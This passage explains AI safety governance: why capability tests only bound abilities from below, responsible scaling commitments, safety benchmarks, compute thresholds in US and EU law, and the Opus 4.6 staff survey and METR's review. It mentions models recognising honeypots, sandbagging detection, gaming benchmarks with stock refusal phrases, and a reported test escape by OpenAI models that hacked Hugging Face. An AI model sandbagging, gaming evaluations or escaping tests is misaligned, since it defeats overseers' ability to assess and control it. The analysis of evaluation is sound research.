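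Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their proposal would probably stop the training of the most advanced models. Readers who find this too drastic can still accept the list, which shows what a developer relies on when it reports that a model failed its tests.

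### What a failed test is worth

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. A model that fails to break into a computer during a test, for example, might succeed with better instructions. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that it was not possible "to truly upper-bound the capabilities" of such models.

When evaluators test a model for a dangerous ability and don't find it, that is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, and that they would find it 90% of the time if it did. After a test that doesn't find it, the chance drops to about 2.4%. If they would find it only half the time, the chance drops to about 11%. But nobody knows how often evaluators would succeed, because measuring that would require a supply of models already known to have the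 ability.

How much a result shows also depends on how hard the task is. According to Karnofsky, most tests in 2024 were deliberately easier than the real threat. An easy test can help rule out danger, but it cannot establish that danger is present. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to replace a biologist as an adviser, but one that answers them well may still be useless to a novice at a laboratory bench.

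Other tests can reveal danger but cannot rule it out. In a "honeypot", researchers give a model an opportunity to do harm when it appears that no one is watching. If the model takes the opportunity, they have evidence that it is dangerous, but if it behaves well, it may have recognized the test.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three common approaches:

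| Approach | If the result is reassuring | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's scores with those of an older model judged safe | The new model is probably no more dangerous | The developer needs a more demanding test |
| Test an ability that experts consider a bottleneck, such as guiding novices through laboratory work | That obstacle remains in place | Other obstacles may remain |
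| Have novices simulate much of an attack, with and without the model | The model adds little, whichever step is hardest | The model probably increases the danger |

The comparison with an older model, like substantial equivalence for medical devices, depends on whether somebody assessed the older product properly. The simulation gives the best evidence but takes the most time and money. Karnofsky suggests a compromise in which people work with a human expert over a chat service, as if the expert were a future AI model. Evaluators can then see where advice helps most and turn those conversations into quick automated tests, which become a proxy for an experiment that is itself a proxy for an attack.

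Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, so the company supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The trial's results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

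### The case for agreeing on a trigger early

The designers of these frameworks knew the tests were imperfect. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains why they thought the tests were worth using anyway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on its policy.

Karnofsky calls these arrangements "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain ability, then certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not. The main argument is that people can agree on a trigger without agreeing about the danger. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the trigger to force a pause soon, while someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated will expect to pay for some tests and carry on.

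A concrete trigger should also bind a company better than a promise to use good judgment. Managers who have promised only good judgment will make their decision when an expensive model is ready to sell and a competitor may be about to release one. If the company has already named the ability and the protection it requires, managers who want to release without that protection have to break a public commitment or explain why it doesn't apply. In Karnofsky's example, the trigger is a model that would give a college-educated person who has perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company must then make sure that users cannot get such help and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

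Early commitments also guide what a company builds. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist. In May 2025, its tests left it uncertain whether a model had crossed the threshold for level 3 protections, and it switched them on as a precaution.

Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought voluntary policies would be enough. METR worried that tests could miss early warnings or give constant false alarms. Karnofsky wrote that it would probably never be possible to completely rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Both also suggested that companies could reserve the right to continue if less careful competitors were racing ahead. This exception makes the commitment easier to sign but weakens it when it is most needed.

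METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. Nine of them used capability thresholds, but only seven of those nine said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Without that step, a low score doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested. The other two, Magic and xAI, were also the two that METR singled out for relying heavily on benchmark scores.

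Anthropic moved away from fixed triggers in February 2026. It had found its preset thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, and it thought a single company could not implement some of the protections planned for higher levels. It also argued that the world might end up less safe if careful developers paused while others continued. The April edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and notes that they may disagree about what counts as strong.

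In the terms of drink-driving law, Anthropic had replaced something close to a rule with a standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day as the February change, Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise them. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had issued nine versions by July 2026. Being able to drop a poor test quickly is valuable, since England's Class 0 fire rating survived for decades after tests had discredited it. But a company that can rewrite its own trigger can also drop a good test that has become inconvenient.

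### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers also measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method of scoring the answers. Most safety benchmarks test how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, rather than what it can do. So these benchmarks are better evidence about a model's safeguards than about whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

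In 2024 Ren and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks tracked general ability. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Later work has found other problems, which would remain even if the scores were unrelated to general ability.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. About four fifths tested only for risks that researchers already understood, and a similar share relied mainly on a pass rate, which counts a rude answer and a deadly one equally unless evaluators weight failures by severity. Just 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled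 reason for the scale. In 68%, the test was a single exchange with the model, although people often have long conversations with models.

The review describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Researchers first reduce an idea such as "safe" to a set of prompts, then reduce the answers to a number, and each step can lose part of the idea. For example, a benchmark might test whether a model "does not help violent people" with 200 blunt requests and score it on whether its answers contain a phrase such as "I can't help". A model could then score well by including that phrase before giving the instructions.

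Yu and colleagues also show how much a refusal rate can leave out. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. But self-harm came up in about 0.05% of real conversations with chatbots and sexual content in about 5.9%. The review's formula multiplies the share of requests that the model does not refuse by how common they are:

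- self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001, or about one in 90,000
- sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009, or about one in 110

The review's published figure for sexual content is lower than the one its formula gives. The two refusal rates look fairly similar, but the resulting frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. The comparison assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, and it doesn't account for how much worse one failure may be than another.

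The review assesses how researchers designed their benchmarks, not how well the scores predict harm. A benchmark could predict harm well or poorly whether or not it is based on a regulation.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a statistical study of what benchmarks have in common. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts to 192 models. They used a method from human exams, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

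probability of the safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model gives the safe answer half the time. When θ is one unit above b, it does so 88% of the time if a is 2 and 62% of the time if a is 0.5.

The researchers then asked how many underlying traits would explain the results of the 134 models with complete scores. A single "safety" trait explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three traits explained 77%. They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, which covers requests whose danger depends on the situation. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a separate paper, also treats safety benchmarks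 as tests of different harms rather than of one shared ability.

Some benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look suspicious. Averaging the scores can hide this trade-off. Suppose a model scores 70% on each of three refusal benchmarks and 90% on one for harmless requests, an average of 75%. Its developer then makes it refuse more requests of both kinds, and the scores become 85% and 60%. The average rises to almost 79%, although the model now refuses four times as many harmless requests.

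The names of the traits are less certain than the finding that there are several. One statistical check favoured two traits over three, and the team says it cannot cleanly decide between the two counts. The two benchmarks behind "contextual harm" were the only ones scored by matching fixed strings of text, so this trait may partly reflect the scoring method. One of those benchmarks, AdvBench, supposedly measures the same thing as HarmBench.

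The study also tested a way to detect sandbagging. The researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible during testing, either on every prompt or only on some. They detected 94% to 97% of these runs by looking for improbable patterns of answers and comparing each model with its own earlier results. But the models were following a simple instruction, and the researchers did not try the method on a model trained to evade it.

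About ten well-chosen questions could reproduce the score on several of the benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. Developers could therefore test a model many times during training instead of once before release. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that matching the full benchmark's score does not show that the benchmark predicts how safe a model will be in use.

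## Training-compute limits and evaluations enter law, 2023–2026

A law that requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities first has to define which models it covers. Nobody knows which models are dangerous until they have been tested, so most lawmakers based the definition on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for the chance of a catastrophe.

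Training compute is easy to estimate. For an ordinary language model, the estimated number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the weights the model learns) times the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With ten times as many parameters, it takes 9 × 10²⁵. These models would fall just short of the two limits that matter in current law, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

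More compute has generally produced more capable models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a model's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly regular rate as compute and data grow, and that models with lower error tend to perform better on practical tasks.

### What the laws count

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first limit. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected its weights and how it did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently knew that the same amount of compute could be harmless in one field and dangerous in another. They meant the figures to be temporary, until the Secretary of Commerce set better ones. President Trump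 revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its training-compute limit at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the European limit covered the leading models of that time, while the American limit was set to cover their successors.

The Act also uses its compute limit differently, as a presumption that can be rebutted. Its extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines accept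 benchmark results as evidence. The Commission can also add a model below the limit to the class if its abilities or reach justify it. On paper, then, the limit determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. Caputo expected the limit to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cut-off in the article and officials have limited time.

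California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. One of his objections was that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law with the same threshold. New York's legislature also used it in the RAISE Act.

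| | Limit | What counts | What follows | Who can change the figure | Can the developer rebut it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Operations used in training | Reports to the government | The Secretary of Commerce | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | All training, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports, security | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Yes, in exceptional cases |
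| SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The first training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Public reports and incident reports, plus a safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ and $100 million in compute | Operations used in training, with a separate rule for distilled models | A safety plan, incident reports and a ban on releases that carry an unreasonable risk | The legislature | No |

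In distillation, a developer uses a large model's answers to train a small one, which can end up nearly as capable for a fraction of the compute. A limit on training compute alone could miss such a model, so the New York bill covered it if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. They agreed to replace the spending tests with the $500 million revenue test and to drop the ban on risky releases. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

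The 10²⁶ figure has remained in use after the order that introduced it ended, much as credit ratings passed from one financial rule to the next. It also appeared in a 2025 federal export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. The Commerce Department never wrote the better definition that was supposed to replace it, and each new legislature could avoid debating a new threshold by borrowing a number that people already knew.

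### The case for compute as a first filter

These limits are best defended as a way to decide which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends using compute to select models for notification and testing, then using the test results to decide which precautions are appropriate. Police use roadside breath tests similarly, to decide which drivers should take a more accurate test at the station.

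Training compute suits a legal limit because a developer can calculate it in advance. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that it gets 40% of that speed in practice. It needs about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and 289 days to reach 10²⁶, so it will know months ahead whether it will exceed the limit. A test of abilities can't be run until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also roughly check a claim about compute from the number of chips and the electricity bill. And because large training runs are expensive, the limit doesn't affect universities and small companies.

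*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Covering a harmless model because it exceeds the compute threshold is therefore a minor mistake, since it only means some paperwork for the developer. The institute thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

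The opposite mistake could do much more harm, because the law may not cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold at all. How often that happens depends on whether the relation between compute and ability stays stable.

### What better methods do to a fixed number

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, which allows comparison of models that had never been run on the same tests. It estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. The table shows how the computation needed for an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would fall at that rate and, for comparison, at a slower one.

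| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the ability drops below even the European limit after about 15 months. Compute and ability diverge in this way without any cheating, because developers want to train models more cheaply whether or not doing so brings them a legal benefit.

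There are two reasons not to take the table too literally. It measures capability by benchmark scores, and the compute needed to train a model that can help with a biological weapon may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train one that can answer test questions. Some improvements in method may also work only in very large training runs, and would then do little for a small developer.

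Supporters of compute limits can also reasonably reply that new abilities tend to appear first in the biggest models. If the law covers those models, regulators learn about a danger a year or two before cheaper models can reproduce it, and can use the time to prepare. On this view, it doesn't matter much that the limit misses the cheaper models.

That reply works only if the leading models are above the threshold. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is mainly about pretraining loss as a basis for limits. He also wrote that public estimates of the models' compute had usually been too high, which counts against the argument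 that outsiders can check how much compute a model used. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the figure includes the training done after pretraining. SB 53 counts that training as well. So most of the Claude models released in 2026 probably weren't "frontier models" under California law, and Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to publish a report before releasing them. (It publishes system cards anyway.) The company itself remains covered if it has trained even one model above the limit. That is quite possible, since Kaplan wrote "most", and a reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more.

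The European limit has done better so far because it is ten times lower, but the margin may be thin. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls well within the Act's presumption, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, another developer could match it with fewer than 10²⁵ about seven months later.

The disclosure also matters for international agreements on AI. As backslashN points out, several proposed agreements depend on monitoring large groups of chips. If training a frontier model takes much less computation than the negotiators assumed, more groups of unmonitored chips will be large enough to train one.

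Caputo had warned in early 2025 that compute limits might stop tracking models' ability, though for a somewhat different reason. He was responding to reports that larger training runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains and that developers were turning to "reasoning" models, which do more computation each time they answer a question. None of the laws in the first table clearly counts that computation. The EU's wording, "cumulative" compute used for training, would have to be read very broadly to include it.

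### Which way should the limit move?

A fixed limit also covers more models as chips become cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI made similar projections and concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the limit over time.

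But the efficiency figures are a reason to lower the limit. After three years of sixfold yearly improvement, 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 produce as much ability as about 2 × 10²⁷ would have in late 2023, which is far more than any model used at that time. A limit meant to catch a given level of ability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to catch only the few most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. A fixed limit will eventually do neither, so lawmakers have to decide which of the two they want.

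The answer is mostly clear from the EU's text, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its limit should rise as those models improve. The American laws are harder to interpret. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines by deaths and damage, and a model that could help kill fifty people doesn't become safer when a hundred other models can do the same.

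The same confusion appeared in a dispute over federal law in October 2026. Anthropic had drafted a bill that classed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right that many more companies will cross that line, but whether this is a fault depends on what their models can do by then. Safety campaigners objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

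Kumar and Manning considered replacing a fixed compute limit with one that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But it would require reliable figures for the largest run, which companies rarely publish, and it would release a model from scrutiny just because someone else had trained a bigger one. SB 53's revenue test is harder to avoid by training efficiently, but it misses a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and has no product to sell yet.

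The EU can adjust its compute threshold most easily. The AI Act instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new statute. California's Department of Technology must advise on the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

### How an evaluation acquires legal force

Once a model exceeds the European training-compute limit, its developer must evaluate it using methods that reflect the state of the art, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. These duties are so broad that a company could not tell from them how much testing is enough.

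The EU filled the gap with a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from more than a thousand interested parties. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model, and send the Commission a report. The code also lets them do less for a model that is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

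Signing is voluntary, but the Act lets developers rely on the code to show that they comply. Developers who don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. England's Approved Document B had much the same status.

A harmonised standard would carry more weight. It is a technical document, written by a European standards body at the Commission's request, that sets out an agreed way to do or test something. Once the EU's official journal lists the standard, a developer who follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must treat the developer as complying with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If the standard names a particular test, passing that test comes very close to meeting the law. European product law has worked this way since the 1980s for products such as toys and lifts, and it is efficient where engineers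 understand how the product fails.

California's SB 53 has a similar effect without prescribing any tests. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including their capability thresholds and their use of outside assessors, and to follow that framework. Evaluations that a company had promised voluntarily therefore become a legal duty once it publishes them in its framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

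This gives a developer some reason to promise less, because a precise threshold is easier to break than a vague one. The statute lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which at least makes a retreat visible. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the general approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design the precautions and gives public bodies some means of checking. The report treats how much detail frameworks should contain as one of the choices California still has to get right.

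In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the incident, because its 2025 text makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called that a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California has also passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but the full register isn't due until January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

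The federal government has gone furthest in combining evaluations and standards in one institution. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center tests models by agreement with their developers and had no power at its founding to forbid a release. Its work can still gain legal force indirectly. California's SB 53, for instance, requires a developer to explain how its framework takes account of national and international standards, so the developer has to address a testing method that NIST endorses.

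### Evaluations in place of standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that mixing up the words "evaluation" and "standard" has done harm. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognized body. In most industries, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, the evaluations came first. A company or research group releases a benchmark, often without consulting anyone, and policymakers begin to treat it as if a standards body had approved it.

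Abdu and Jacobs argue that because nobody has agreed which evaluation suits which purpose, a developer can choose the ones that make its model look good. In their view, authority also shifts towards whoever writes the tests. People who knew about children, or elected politicians, used to decide questions such as whether a chatbot is safe for children. If the answer is a score, AI engineers decide, and many of them work for the company that sells the chatbot. Abdu and Jacobs quote OpenAI's website, which offers the company's evaluations as proof that it leads in child safety, bias and elections.

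Abdu and Jacobs also see the comparison with standards in arguments for delaying regulation. Their example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was far less developed than the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for money for research to improve it. The passage they quote also supports a milder reading, since Amodei wanted the research so that a system of tests and audits would work. Their essay analyzes how people talk and doesn't measure how often officials have mistaken a benchmark for a standard.

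Their description of the order of events is still hard to dispute, although the EU fits it only in part. The Code of Practice went through a broad public consultation and came before any harmonised standard for these models, but it relies on tests that companies and evaluators had already developed.

It's less clear that a proper standards process would produce better tests. The large-scale fire test for cladding was a British Standard, yet its designers could not explain its pass mark. A committee can make a test legitimate, in the sense that the people affected had a say in it, without making it valid. Abdu and Jacobs accept much of this. They note that powerful companies have steered standards bodies to serve their own interests, and say that turning evaluations into standards would not solve the problem by itself. They want governments, with the public represented, to decide what a model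 should achieve and for whom before choosing the measurements.

### Whom the evaluators serve

Some people who want governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) think the outside groups that evaluate AI companies' models have mostly helped those companies.

Part of the argument is about the burden of proof. If a company proceeds unless an evaluator finds a dangerous ability, the public has to prove danger. Critics say companies should have to prove safety instead, since leading researchers have warned that the technology could kill everyone. The evaluators do not claim they can prove safety. The UK AI Security Institute has stated that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to call any system safe.

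Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Companies decide which evaluators see a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Staff move between companies and evaluators, and METR had advised Anthropic on the policy under which Anthropic's models were to be tested. Evaluators may lose access if they complain too loudly, but keeping quiet may give the impression that nothing is wrong. The critics add that they know of no release that an outside evaluation has blocked, and that evaluation work has drawn money and talent away from campaigning for laws that could block releases.

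Defenders answer that such laws are more likely to pass if evaluators already exist, because binding tests need somebody able to run them, and it is much easier to make an existing arrangement compulsory than to invent one in a statute. They also point out that the EU, California and New York have now legislated, partly with the evaluators' help. They add that people who understand a new industry well enough to regulate it have often worked in it, as financial regulators have.

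This account of how laws get passed is persuasive, but regulators also found credit-rating agencies convenient, and banks were later able to shop for ratings. The statute would therefore have the same independence problem unless it addressed it, for example by letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

The laws differ on the burden of proof more than either side tends to admit. Under the EU's Act, a developer above the limit has to assess its model's risks and keep them acceptable, and the Commission can demand the evidence. California's law mostly requires a developer to publish its plan and follow it. Some defenders compare the present stage to the early history of American drug regulation. In 1938 Congress first required makers to show that a new drug was safe, and in 1962 that it worked. Each law followed a disaster, and an agency already existed to do the reviewing.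 That agency could refuse a drug whose maker withheld the data, whereas an evaluator who works by agreement can test only what the company chooses to share.

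## AI safety tests that stopped telling models apart, 2025–2026

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests for dangerous abilities, so the law can work only as well as those tests do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that most of its automated tests for one such ability were no longer useful because the model scored too high on them. Researchers call this saturation, and it means the tests can no longer tell models apart.

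Anthropic still had to decide whether Opus 4.6 was too capable at doing AI research without human help, and it decided largely by asking 16 staff members.

### From catastrophe to a questionnaire

Anthropic worries that AI systems could one day do the work of large research teams. Progress in weapons, energy or robotics might then become fast enough to threaten international security. Nobody can test a model for that outcome, so the company worked with a series of narrower questions:

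1. Could the model automate research in any field where very fast progress would be dangerous?
2. Could it automate AI research, the field that Anthropic understands best and in which it expects models to be strong early?
3. Could it fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely? The company called this capability threshold "AI R&D-4".
4. Could it score above certain marks on a set of research and programming tasks?
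5. Did Anthropic's staff think it could replace the entry-level researcher?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A "no" at any later step was meant to support a "no" at the first.

As with developers' other capability tests, the results were reassuring only when a model failed. A model that can do the tasks may still fall short of a junior researcher, because the job also involves choosing what to work on, keeping a project going for weeks and dealing with colleagues.

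### The task scores

These results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best score.

| Task | Mark set by Anthropic | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level computer code | 100 times faster | 190 times faster, or 427 with experimental tools |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
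| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions |
| Improve a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Forecast a time series, medium version (lower is better) | 5.8 | 5.76 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex test cases | 65.8% |
| A second set of research tasks, combined score | 0.6 | 0.612 |

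The model did not reach the mark on the compiler or on the harder forecasting problem, but Anthropic judged the tests saturated or nearly saturated and said it would discontinue the first set. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had "just barely reached" the marks three months earlier, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025).

A model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. On low-level code, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its best result when Anthropic gave it better, experimental tools. The company estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. By that measure, the tools raised the model's best result from roughly a day's work to more than a week's. Someone who had seen only the standard result would have badly underestimated the model.

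The thresholds were not very consistent with each other. Anthropic also had an earlier "checkpoint" for a lower level of ability, which it measured with 45 hard programming problems. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, narrowly missing the threshold of 22.5, even though it passed most of the thresholds for the higher level.

Biology tests had similar problems. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass all six tasks in a computational biology set. In a separate trial, Anthropic asked people with doctoral-level expertise to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted their critical errors, up to a maximum of 18. It had treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles to carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory.

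This made the warning harder to trigger but did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors. Users of Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, but they had four days instead of three, so the figures don't show that the newer model was less helpful.

Comparing each model with the last one also has a weakness, as Anthropic itself has pointed out. If every model is only slightly better at biology than its predecessor, a developer can keep concluding that little has changed while the models pass a dangerous level. The same thing can happen with a chain of medical devices that the FDA clears by comparing each one with an earlier device.

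### Sixteen members of staff

With the tasks saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey about whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. The company had surveyed 18 heavy users about Opus 4.5. This time it included people who used the model less, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but people with less experience of a model also know less about what it can do.

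Eleven of the 16 answered that replacement was unlikely within three months, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who hadn't said it was unlikely. Several had also said things that seemed to conflict with their answers, for example that the model probably couldn't manage a week-long task even with help. According to the system card, each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

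Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models would probably cross it in the near future. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. But they also reported that it lacked taste, struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic's records of the model's use included many real research tasks that it failed but that a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

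### METR's review

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as "very low". METR reviewed that part of the report and sent Anthropic two versions of its findings in April, one on the text as written and one allowing for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both in May.

The most damaging finding in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was that the lowest option staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance of crossing the threshold at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement that it was unlikely. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

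METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter well, whatever they answered. Its randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed what it could do with better tools. METR rated both problems as significant.

It rated the sample size as a minor problem. Even if the 16 were a random sample and all of them had said no from the start, the result would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues saying yes. (That is the upper end of a 95% confidence range.)

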